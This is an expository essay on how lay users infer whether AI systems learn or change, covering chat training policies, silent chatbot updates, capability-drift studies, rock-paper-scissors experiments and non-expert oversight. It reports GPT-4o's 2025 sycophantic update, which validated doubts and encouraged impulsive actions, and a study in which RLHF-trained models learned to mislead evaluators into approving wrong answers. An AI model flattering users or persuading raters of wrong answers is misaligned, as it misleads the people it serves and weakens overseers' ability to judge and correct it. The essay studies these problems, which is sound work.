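In the summer of 2024, Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 53.8% did not know that companies could use their chats to improve a model, 35.8% did know, and 10.5% did not believe that it happened. When asked whether they could opt out, 76.5% were unsure and 14.1% knew that they could.

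The survey measured whether people knew about company practice, which they could have learned from the news or a settings menu. It did not measure whether they had noticed a chatbot learning from them, and those who did not know about the training may have had no opinion on whether it happened. Nearly everyone in the sample used ChatGPT, so the 10.5% were probably wrong about their own chats unless they had opted out or used a business account.

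ChatGPT's settings may have added to the confusion between storing chats and training on them, because one control used to cover both. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), a study of users' comments, quotes someone who noticed that the opt-out's label had changed from "chat history and model training" to wording that mentions only improving the model for everyone.

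Companies' current policies differ mainly in how users can keep their chats out of training:

- OpenAI trains on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). The same setting covers remembered information. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from business and education workspaces.
- Anthropic trains on chats from personal accounts if the user allows it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules. This policy dates from 2025, and Anthropic adds that it will not use a deleted conversation in future training.
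- Google and Meta both stated in 2025 that they could train on chats, and neither offered a clear way to opt out, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). Microsoft did offer one. These policies may have changed since.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* describes Anthropic's arrangement as opt-out, while Anthropic presents it as the user's choice. Both descriptions can be accurate if the option is already selected when the user sees it.

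A person with an ordinary ChatGPT account who thinks "it learns from what I type" is right in the sense that the chat may help train a later model. The chat does not change the weights of the model they are talking to.

### A correction that seems to have stuck

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether a small museum is open on Mondays. ChatGPT answers yes, and the user corrects it. A week later the user asks again and gets the right answer. The change has at least five possible causes, though the user would naturally conclude that ChatGPT learned from the correction.

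| Possible cause | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The correction is still in the context | Ask in the old chat and in new chats without memory | Only the old chat reliably gives the right answer |
| Memory | Ask in new chats with and without memory | Right answers are much more common with memory |
| Web search | Ask with and without search | Right answers are much more common with search |
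| A new model | Ask the old and new models, without memory or search | The new model is right much more often |
| Chance | Ask one model many times, without memory or search | Right and wrong answers both turn up often |

The question's wording has to stay the same in every test, because "Is it closed on Mondays?" suggests an answer that "When is it open?" does not. Each test should also change only one thing, since the causes can combine. For example, OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details to write a better search query. Users can test for the effect of a new model only while the company still offers the old one.

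A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and it is easy to underestimate how often an answer changes by chance. If a chatbot gets a museum's hours right 40% of the time, then about 40% of users who got a wrong answer last week will get a right one if they ask again this week, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

Testing ChatGPT's memory by asking about the museum in ordinary chats could give it something new to remember. Temporary chats avoid this problem because they never create or update memories, and the user can choose at the start whether they draw on existing ones. The user could therefore ask the question in ten temporary chats with personalisation and ten without, keeping search off in all of them. Personalised chats also follow custom instructions and can use plugins, so the user would need to clear or disable those first.

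Suppose nine of the ten personalised chats give the right answer, compared with three of the others. A difference that large in either direction would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so memory would be the likely cause. To find out whether the memory came from the correction, the user would have to remove the correction and repeat the test. Deleting the chat may not be enough, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately and deletions can take time to take effect.

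A quicker but cruder test is to have a friend who has never discussed the museum with ChatGPT ask it the same question several times. If the friend also gets the right answer every time, the correction probably did not affect the answer.

### Why one user can hardly detect training on pooled chats

The table leaves out training on the user's own chat because no ordinary test could isolate its effect. Any effect would appear in a new model, which would also differ from the old one in its other training data and perhaps its design. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training included that chat. Users could not train such a pair, though the company could in principle.

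Even with both models available, the effect would probably be too small to find. Suppose that 1,000 people have corrected the same mistake about the museum, that the company trains on all their chats, and that this raises the model's accuracy on the question from 40% to 90%. If each chat contributed equally, one person's correction would be responsible for 0.05 percentage points. The formula used earlier for cooking videos gives the number of answers needed from each model to detect a difference between 89.95% and 90%:

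(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8995 × 0.1005 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 5.7 million

Some chats may contribute more than others, and the first few corrections might matter more than the last. But users can't tell whether their correction was among the first few, or whether the company used it at all. Anthropic, for instance, filters or obscures sensitive data in the chats it uses.

An invented fact would give the user a better chance of detecting whether a model was trained on their chats. For example, a user could tell a chatbot that the clock tower in an imaginary village has 413 steps. If a later model gives that number to a stranger with search switched off, training on the chat is the most likely explanation, provided the user has not mentioned the tower anywhere else. If the model does not give the number, the user has learned almost nothing, because a model could easily train on a single mention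 of the tower and still be unable to repeat it. Lin notes that the passages models reproduce from their training data tend to be standard phrases or famous texts, which appear many times.

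## Noticing that a chatbot has been changed

One person can hardly detect how their own chats affected a model, but a company can change a chatbot for everyone overnight, and people often say they have noticed. Such a claim can include judgements about whether something changed, what changed, and why. For example, a user may correctly notice that a chatbot's replies have become shorter but conclude that the company has replaced the model, when it has only added an instruction to be brief. The user may also think the company did this to save money, when it wanted to stop the chatbot rambling.

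*Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience without public disclosure to match. A company can change the model's weights, a safety filter, or the rules that decide which model answers a request. Users can rarely verify such changes themselves, but in a few cases the developer later explained what had happened, so what users said can be checked against that explanation.

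### An update that flattered people

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI agreed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and added that the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

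These users noticed a real change and described it well. Unlike the participants in the sham experiments, they had little reason to expect one, because OpenAI had thought the update would be subtle and had not publicised it. This applies most to the first people who complained, since anyone who read their posts before opening ChatGPT already knew what to look for.

OpenAI's own checks had mostly missed the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight than the testers' doubts.

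Users liked the update in the trial but complained about it a few days later. The trial measured ratings of replies, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. People may enjoy each compliment and only later realise that the chatbot praises everything. Or most people may have liked the new version all along, and only a small minority complained. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so objections from one in a thousand would have meant 500,000 people. OpenAI gives neither the size of the trial nor the number of complaints, so either explanation is possible.

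Users' ratings probably also helped to cause the problem. In this stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The effect of adding such a signal depends on its weight, w:

total score = (1 − w) × main score + w × user rating

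Suppose an honest reply has a main score of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. If the user rating has a weight w of 0.2 and the main score has the remaining 0.8, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If w is 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights, but it similarly believes that the new signals together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

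OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. So even with full access to the training process, OpenAI could say only that the ratings had probably contributed.

A user who gave a warm reply a thumbs-up may have meant "thank you", but may have helped train a model that flattered other users. The dog trainers had a similar problem when they used rewards as messages and the learner simply collected them. OpenAI did not report in either statement what users thought had caused the flattery, so the case shows that people can notice a change, but not how well they can explain it.

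### Three faults on Claude's servers

In August and early September 2025, many users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained that its answers had got worse, especially when it wrote code. Some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately limiting quality or had quietly changed the models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* recounts. Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's report:

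- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4.
- A misconfiguration corrupted some output. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program for the chips it runs on, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

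The 16% is a peak, so it is a poor measure of the whole period. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), describes a fault, presumably the routing error, that affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4 and got worse from August 29. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, reports that the trouble lasted 56.5 hours for Opus 4 and 4.1.

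The Decoder concludes that users were right. Quality had fallen, and those who suspected a different model were not far off, since a request sent to the wrong server may get an unusual answer. It is less clear whether users were right to suspect deliberate weakening. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, and the faults it found give the denial some support, since corrupting people's output would be an unlikely way to save money. But a bug and a deliberate cut can produce identical replies, so users could not tell from Claude's behaviour which had happened, and outsiders still have to rely mainly on Anthropic's account.

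How easily one person could notice a fault depended on its symptoms. Some replies contained odd characters, which hardly ever happens normally, so a single example was good evidence. A general decline is much harder to spot. Suppose Claude normally fails 20% of someone's coding requests, and fails 40% of those that go to the wrong server. With 16% of requests affected, the overall failure rate rises only to 23.2%. Detecting that rise reliably would take about 2,600 requests before the fault and 2,600 during it, by the formula used earlier for cooking videos, but the 16% rate lasted about an hour. Many users together could produce that many requests, and their reports led Anthropic to the bugs after its internal checks had missed them.

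### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

A similar dispute arose in 2026 over Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. This time, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes it had made.

| In effect | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent |
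| March 26 to April 10 | After an hour's pause, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| April 16 to April 20 | A new instruction limited the length of replies | A 3% drop on one of Anthropic's tests |

People who called Claude forgetful were describing almost exactly what the second change did, since the model no longer had access to the reasoning behind its earlier decisions. Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too fast. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because it also stopped the system from reusing stored work, but nobody could have inferred the connection from the replies. People who thought the model itself had got worse were wrong, because, as Willison (2026) points out, the problems were in the software around the models.

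Suspicious users had a better case about why the change was made than they had in 2025. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it deliberately lowered the default effort, knowing from its tests that this made results slightly worse. The company's reason was that high effort sometimes took so long that the program appeared to have frozen. It told users about the change in a message inside the product, and they could switch back, though most didn't. Anthropic's statement is accurate if "models" refers only to the weights, but that distinction made no difference to someone using Claude Code. Less reasoning also uses less computing power, and users could not have told from the replies whether that had influenced the decision.

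Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Some of its staff were using a different version from the public, and two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug from them. Some customers doubted the account Anthropic later published, and Fortune (2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. Fortune also mentions complaints from cybersecurity professionals and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD, so many of the people who noticed these faults were experts. Lay users may be worse at noticing faults, or may give a chatbot fewer tasks that would reveal them.

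### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A chatbot that starts failing at a familiar task may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but respond differently to the same request. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Unlike users, they could be sure the requests had not changed, because they gave both versions of each model the same questions.

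GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. Its accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average reply on that task shrank from 638 characters to about 4. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers vary when the model hasn't changed. Two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version disagreed on 2.8% of the opinion questions in March and 7.0% in June. Between March and June, 27% of its answers changed, far more than chance would explain.

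The results for code show how a chatbot can seem to get worse while it improves. In March, 52% of GPT-4's programs ran as delivered and passed the tests, compared with 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the time and the March version still passed 52%.

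An early version of the paper left out that second comparison and tested only prime numbers. In their commentary *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to both choices. When they tested numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", with neither really checking. They argued that a model gets its abilities from its long initial training, which companies don't repeat, while later, cheaper fine-tuning changes how it behaves.

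The revised paper used 500 primes and 500 other numbers, and the March version still scored 84%. This doesn't settle the objection, because the two tests used very different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor chose numbers with no factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues sampled from all the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that called everything prime except those easy cases would also score about 84%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way, and some of its written reasoning was sound. But the score is compatible with a model that could not test for primes in March either, and so had little ability to lose.

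This distinction is less comforting to users. If a prompt that took someone weeks to perfect stops working, knowing that a different prompt would still get the right answer hardly helps. But users may be wrong to conclude that the chatbot has become less capable in general. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so some people would have seen an answer get better and others would have seen one get worse. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very hard to say whether either model was improving or declining overall.

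Narayanan and Kapoor also mention an explanation popular among sceptics, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more, although the chatbot itself has not changed. The 2023 study can't show how often this happens, because it tested fixed versions of the models and never asked users what they had noticed.

### Unnoticed changes and unconfirmed complaints

Well-known cases are a biased sample, because they became well known when something turned out to be wrong. They leave out changes nobody noticed and complaints that had no basis.

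*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) gives a probable example of the first kind. Researchers collected answers from Claude models every day in September 2026 and also asked each model for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026, but on six days it gave August. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it scored the reforms lower (3.41 against 3.67), though its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. Models are unreliable about their cutoffs, but the simultaneous changes suggest that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. The researchers add that someone using the chat interface could have noticed the change only by asking the model about itself.

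Larger changes can also be hard to see in everyday use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who accessed ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, with the model's name unchanged. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Someone who mostly asks short questions would have had little chance to notice.

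Users often complain about AI products. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), a post on a site that collects criticisms of AI, lists Reddit complaints about Perplexity, DeepSeek, Gemini, Codex and Claude from a single week in August. These complaints don't establish that the products had got worse, and some were about prices, usage limits or the loss of a favourite model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, similarly found that reactions to new releases mix views about ability with views about access, continuity and emotional attachment.

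If people complain nearly all the time, complaints will accompany nearly every real fault whether or not anyone has noticed it. Suppose that users complain about a chatbot in 50 weeks of the year and that it has a serious fault in five weeks. All five faults would probably fall in weeks with complaints even if the complaints were unrelated to the faults, and at least 45 of the weeks with complaints would have no serious fault. A sudden rise in complaints is better evidence that people noticed something, as are complaints that closely match the fault, such as flattery or forgetfulness. Developers already give new versions to some users and not others, so they could measure this directly by asking both groups whether the chatbot had changed and counting the misses and false alarms.

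It is harder to show that a particular complaint is unfounded, since outsiders usually have only the company's denial to go on. When OpenAI denied in 2023 that it had made GPT-4 worse, the people who suspected a decline took the denial as further deception.

Some users look for other evidence. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, people who had chosen a top model in ChatGPT found the name of a smaller one, GPT-5.5 mini, in the data returned with ChatGPT's replies. Someone who appears to be on OpenAI's staff replied that account activity could temporarily limit access to some models, which makes the suspected downgrade plausible. Another user proposed running the same task through a subscription and through the API, the paid service for developers, and argued that a difference would confirm a swap, but results can differ even when the model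 is the same. In the spring of 2026, Claude Code performed worse than usual while Anthropic's API was unaffected, although both were using the same models.

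## When lay inferences are accurate across the cases

The people who complained about Claude Code in 2026 were right that it had become forgetful, but they could not tell why from its replies. Users' beliefs about the other systems were just as uneven in accuracy. The table compares the cases on six questions a user might ask.

| Question | Best evidence | How accurate people were | Main limits |
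|---|---|---|---|
| Does it adapt? | Facebook interviews; fixed word puzzles | Many missed a real filter, and many saw adaptation in fixed puzzles | Different people made the two errors, and researchers had suggested the adaptation |
| How far has it learned? | Ratings of the scripted dog and the two robots | Fairly good when learning showed in performance, poor when it didn't | Observers knew the task, and a steady rise is easy to guess |
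| Which signals does it use? | Tests of TikTok and YouTube; the office display | Often right that a signal counts, often wrong about how much | The accounts in the tests mostly belonged to other people or to programs |
| What is it optimising? | Interviews about the frozen lake | Some people added goals, such as safety | Very little evidence, and the main robot study told people the goals |
| What is its update rule? | Dog training; the Nest | Poor for reward-maximising dogs, roughly right that the Nest copied adjustments | Trainers' feedback is indirect evidence of belief, and the Nest's algorithm was unpublished |
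| How long and how widely does a change last? | Interviews about chatbot memory | Often wrong, or right only about an earlier version | Small sample, and the product kept changing |

People were most accurate at judging how much a learner had progressed, which mostly means judging performance they can see. They were least accurate about the update rule and how long changes last. This ranking is rough because each row involves different systems, people and scoring methods.

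Four differences between the systems might explain the pattern:

- how visible the relevant change is
- how closely the system resembles a learner people already know, such as a dog or another person
- whether users can run controlled tests
- how quickly effects follow their causes

Most comparisons between the cases can't separate these explanations. The scripted dog and TikTok's feed, for example, differ in at least three of the four ways. Experiments that keep most of these conditions the same are more informative, and some of the best use a children's game.

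### Rock, paper, scissors against a patterned opponent

In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul had people play against computer opponents with fixed habits. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for 218 players, who each played 300 rounds against one of seven bots. The bots followed their patterns 90% of the time, so a player who knew the pattern from the start could win about 90% of the rounds. A player who never found it would win about a third.

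- Four bots based each move on the previous one, either their own or the player's. One of them simply copied what the player had just played. Players won between 57.9% and 66.5% of rounds against these four.
- Two bots changed their behaviour according to the last result. One repeated its move after a win, switched to the move that would beat it after a loss, and switched to the move that would lose to it after a tie. Players won 41.3% and 39.7% of rounds against these two.
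- The last bot combined the previous result with how it had changed its move the time before. Players won 34.1%, no better than chance.

Individual players probably differed widely around the average of about 60%. That average would result if a little under half of them knew the rule throughout and the rest only guessed.

In all seven conditions, players saw every move, got the result at once and could try whatever they liked, so these factors can't explain why they did so much worse against some bots. The harder patterns were more difficult to think of, but they also required players to remember more, and the win rates alone don't show which was the main obstacle.

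Cross and colleagues tried to separate the two using an AI agent built on a large language model. The agent proposes rules that an opponent might be following, checks how well each predicts the opponent's moves, and acts on the best. Its results resembled people's against six of the seven bots. When the researchers told it the true rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six bots, including both that responded to the last result. Letting it keep more candidate rules made little difference, but advising it to watch what its opponent did after a win, a loss and a tie raised its win rates against those two bots to 67% and 72%.

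The agent's main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right kind of rule. People may have the same difficulty, but the agent had a complete record of the game, so it is a poor guide to how much forgetting matters in people. It also did badly against the copying bot, which people found easy. Cross and colleagues say researchers still need to test how such hints affect people.

### Opponents that learn

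An earlier experiment bears more directly on learning from interaction alone, because the bots actually learned and the players knew nothing about them. Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, recruited 194 students to each play 300 rounds against one of eight bots. Each bot counted certain habits in the player's moves, predicted the next move from those counts, and played the move that would beat it.

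The simplest bots kept three counts. One of these bots counted how often players switched to the move that beats their last one, switched to the move that loses to it, or repeated it. Most players beat these bots (17 of 21 for one and 22 of 26 for the other). The most complex bots kept 27 counts and usually won. Against the two most successful, only 4 of 20 players and 4 of 26 avoided losing overall. Of the three bots with nine counts, two roughly drew with their players and one lost.

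A player could beat a simple bot without realising that it was learning, by repeating whatever has just worked and changing when it stops working. Suppose someone has gone up 40 times, gone down 30 times and repeated 30 times, and has just played rock. The bot predicts paper and plays scissors, so another rock wins. The player can win ten rounds in a row by repeating rock before the count for repeating reaches 40. Brockbank and Vul report who won, but not how many players worked out that the bot was learning from them.

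Bots did better when they exploited habits that people had shown more strongly when playing each other in an earlier study (a correlation of 0.96 across the eight bots). Players seem to have had trouble noticing or changing these habits. Feed users have a similar problem, since they can't predict a system that learns from their behaviour unless they know how they have behaved.

### Which of the four explanations fits best

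The best-supported explanation is that people infer accurately when a system resembles a familiar learner and really works like that learner. In the 2019 dog experiments, people had much more success with algorithms that treated praise as a message. They could watch the results of their training immediately whichever algorithm controlled the dog, so visibility and speed don't explain the difference. In the later experiment with a row of tiles, how readily a learner gave up old lessons probably mattered too.

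A familiar model can mislead people if the new system works differently. Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler (2020), in *Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems*, interviewed ten regular Netflix users. One thought Netflix worked like Amazon, which tells shoppers what other buyers of an item also bought. Ngo and colleagues think this analogy also made people feel they had little control, because no one can change what other customers bought.

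Visibility matters, since users noticed ChatGPT's flattery but not the posts that Facebook had hidden. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, gives more direct evidence. For seven weeks in 2019, 25 LGBTQ+ people completed weekly tasks about social media platforms, including listing changes they had noticed. When DeVito asked specifically about algorithm changes, slightly under half of the changes they named were actually to visible features. DeVito suggests that people notice new features more easily and may then overlook changes they cannot see. However, the study did not check whether the reported changes had happened.

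Seeing a change isn't enough to understand it. People kept rewarding their dogs even as they watched them circle without going home. Rock, paper, scissors players saw every move the bots made and still didn't understand how the bots were changing. Hardly anyone realised that a feed was ranking posts by their commas, even though the commas were visible.

Being able to test a system did not reliably help people understand it. People could type as many words as they liked into the random mood meter, but many still believed it. Dog trainers who could preview the effect of each reward were no more successful than those who couldn't. In both cases, people may not have known what to compare. People sometimes get a good comparison from ordinary life. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, by DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, describes a student who had come from Singapore to the United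 States on an exchange. Instagram did not start putting American friends ahead of those in Singapore, so the student concluded that location didn't affect the feed. This was a sensible inference, although closer contact with the friends in Singapore could have hidden a small effect of location. None of the studies properly tested whether having a comparison helps, which would mean giving some users a second account and others only one.

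Speed is the hardest explanation to assess because slow effects are usually also invisible. Training a model on users' chats is slow, invisible, untestable by one person and unlike any familiar learner. All four explanations predict that users will fail to detect it, so this case can't distinguish between them. A similar problem arises with the robots that learned something before their behaviour showed it, because the delay coincided with a lack of visible change. An experiment could separate speed from visibility by delaying a feed's response by a day while immediately showing half its users what it has recorded.

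### Mistaken causes and overrated understanding

Quick effects can also make people see a cause where there is none, which psychologists call illusory causation. A standard measure of whether an action makes a difference is

ΔP = P(outcome after the action) − P(outcome without the action)

Suppose a user presses "Not interested" on 16 days out of 20, and the feed seems better the next day after 12 of those days and after three of the four days without a press. ΔP is 12/16 − 3/4 = 0, so the button made no difference. But the user has 12 apparent successes to remember and only four days for comparison. In laboratory tasks, people tend to overestimate an action's effect more when the outcome is common anyway and when they act often. Both conditions are likely for someone who presses the button whenever an unwanted video appears.

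The 17 experiments described earlier don't contradict this. People in them rarely felt more likely to win because they had chosen, whereas the button's user is drawing a conclusion from a series of outcomes.

People also overrate how well they understand things, which makes their confidence a poor guide to accuracy. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, they rated their understanding of those four lower than before. Their ratings fell more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

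One explanation is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. The same confusion could explain why AuPair's untaught users became more confident over five days without understanding the recommender any better. They had probably become more comfortable with its controls.

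People can overestimate how well they understand AI, as they do with zippers. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found this illusion in people without technical training who were trying to understand a system that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI may also strengthen the illusion, because people may mistake an answer they can easily look up for something they already know.

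### How much comes from interaction alone

Many beliefs about feeds come partly from other people. In interviews, DeVito and colleagues asked 28 people aged 19 to 25 where their ideas about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram had come from. Of the 28, 89% had drawn on the platform itself, and half had combined this with outside sources such as friends and the news. About 11 had therefore relied on the platform alone.

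Even those 11 may not have worked everything out from the feed's behaviour, because the researchers counted any information from the platform, including its buttons. One participant thought Facebook must consider what posts are about, because it offered a button for seeing less content of a certain kind. It can also be hard to say which source a belief came from. Another participant had noticed in high school that likes and comments affected the feed, and became surer of this when their partner, who had read it on Reddit, agreed.

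The interviewers asked people to arrange cards showing what they thought the platform considered, then offered them extra cards. Seventeen people had flexible theories, and some changed their arrangements a great deal. Eight defended their original theories, and they tended to have relied on the platform alone. They may have been overconfident, since they had little outside information to correct them. But everyone who relied only on the platform had above-average internet skills, so some may have had good reason to trust their observations. The researchers had no accurate account of the platforms to compare the theories with.

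DeVito's later study looked at how such theories change. It sorted them into four levels of detail:

1. An algorithm does something. One participant called it "internet magic".
2. It has a particular effect, such as deciding which posts friends see.
3. It weighs several factors, such as comments and the type of post.
4. It combines these factors in a certain order, often with "if" and "then" steps.

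People at the third level kept a mental list of possible factors, which they added to, dropped from or reweighted as they tried to work out what the platform was doing. Such theories are hard to disprove, like those of the people who kept adding features when predicting the 25 ranking algorithms. People with third- and fourth-level theories also learned of more algorithm changes from friends and the news than the others. Their theories may be more detailed because they had heard more, rather than because they were better observers.

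All ten Netflix users interviewed by Ngo and colleagues thought that Netflix collects data, builds a profile of the user, compares users or films, and then produces recommendations. Many recommenders broadly work this way, but the interview questions may have prompted this description. The interviewers asked what data Netflix used and what happened to the data "in order to generate recommendations", so they had already mentioned the first and last steps. The description also leaves out how quickly the profile changes and how long it keeps an old preference. The users were unsure about the details and often speculated. One thought that Netflix took account of what her Facebook friends had watched.

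### Lay users compared with experts

Few studies compare lay users with experts, and none discussed here gave both groups the same learning system and scored their accounts against a record of how it worked. In Ngo and colleagues' study, a computer science researcher and an unemployed arts graduate both gave the four-step outline, but two people are too few to show whether expertise makes the details more accurate.

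Research on other subjects suggests that lay inferences may be more accurate in outline than in detail. *The People versus Behavioral Science*, which is about why people obey rules, found that lay and scientific views agreed closely in outline, but suggests that they may diverge more on how each process works. In physics, for example, most people have heard of force and gravity, but their explanations of a ball toss differ substantially from a physicist's.

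Experts have limits too. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay explanations as coarse and full of gaps, but adds that scientists may not be so different. The illusion of explanatory depth also affects experts, and most of the students who believed that AI was improving an ordinary mouse studied technical subjects. An engineer who knows how recommenders generally work would think of more possible rules than most users and know to check for viewing time. But without the company's records, the engineer would still have to infer from the next few videos whether a particular skip had counted.

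## Relying on non-experts to oversee learning systems

Companies and regulators often rely on people without technical training to notice, report or correct faults in AI systems. This non-expert oversight includes at least four jobs, which require people to infer different things.

| Job | Example | What the person has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating outputs | Giving a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up | Nothing about learning, unless they want to foresee what the rating will teach, which depends on the update rule and how widely a change spreads |
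| Correcting a system in use | Telling a feed to show fewer wedding videos | Which signals it uses, its update rule and how long a change lasts |
| Reporting faults | Complaining that a chatbot has become forgetful | Whether its behaviour has changed |
| Deciding when to trust or stop it | Checking an AI's advice only on certain kinds of case | How far it has learned and, for unfamiliar cases, what it is optimising |

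Lay users should be more useful for reporting faults than for correcting them, because reporting a fault mostly requires noticing that something is wrong, while correcting a system depends on the inferences people make worst. Rating a system and deciding whether to trust it also depend on knowledge of the subject, since someone who knows no chemistry can't tell whether an AI's chemistry is any good.

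### Raters who approve wrong answers

Many chatbot makers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. This works as intended only if raters can recognise a good answer. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people routinely treat fluency and confidence as signs of truth, and that language models can be fluent and confident when wrong.

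In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained some models to answer questions and write programs, rewarding them on an imperfect measure of correctness. They trained others with a reward given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. The imperfect reward raised human approval much more, but evaluators also approved wrong answers more often. The strict reward made the models more accurate, yet approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, these models' explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

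A company that tracks only raters' approval could mistake a more persuasive model for a more accurate one. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval of 60%. If further training makes the wrong answers persuasive enough that raters approve 60% of them, overall approval rises to 75%, although the model is no more accurate. Users' ratings probably contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 in a similar way.

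The models in the 2024 study are old, but newer ones don't remove the problem. Raters will find it harder to spot a wrong answer as the questions get harder, unless they can check it independently, for example by running the program.

### Understanding a system and catching its mistakes

Correcting a system can mean changing what it does next or fixing what it has already produced. People who trained simulated dogs had trouble changing the dogs' behavior because they misjudged how the dogs would use rewards. People can fix an output without understanding how the system learns, but one might expect them to do it better if they know how it works.

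Rismani and colleagues tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a job application letter using an assistant that suggested ways to continue the text. Before writing, half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

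People who saw the longer video did better on questions about how the assistant worked, but their letters contained more mistakes for their length (by 0.67 standard deviations), and they accepted more of the faulty suggestions per word. They also found the assistant somewhat easier to use. Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one plausible reading, that the explanation made the system seem more competent and so led people to trust it too much. The two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates and wrote letters of similar overall quality.

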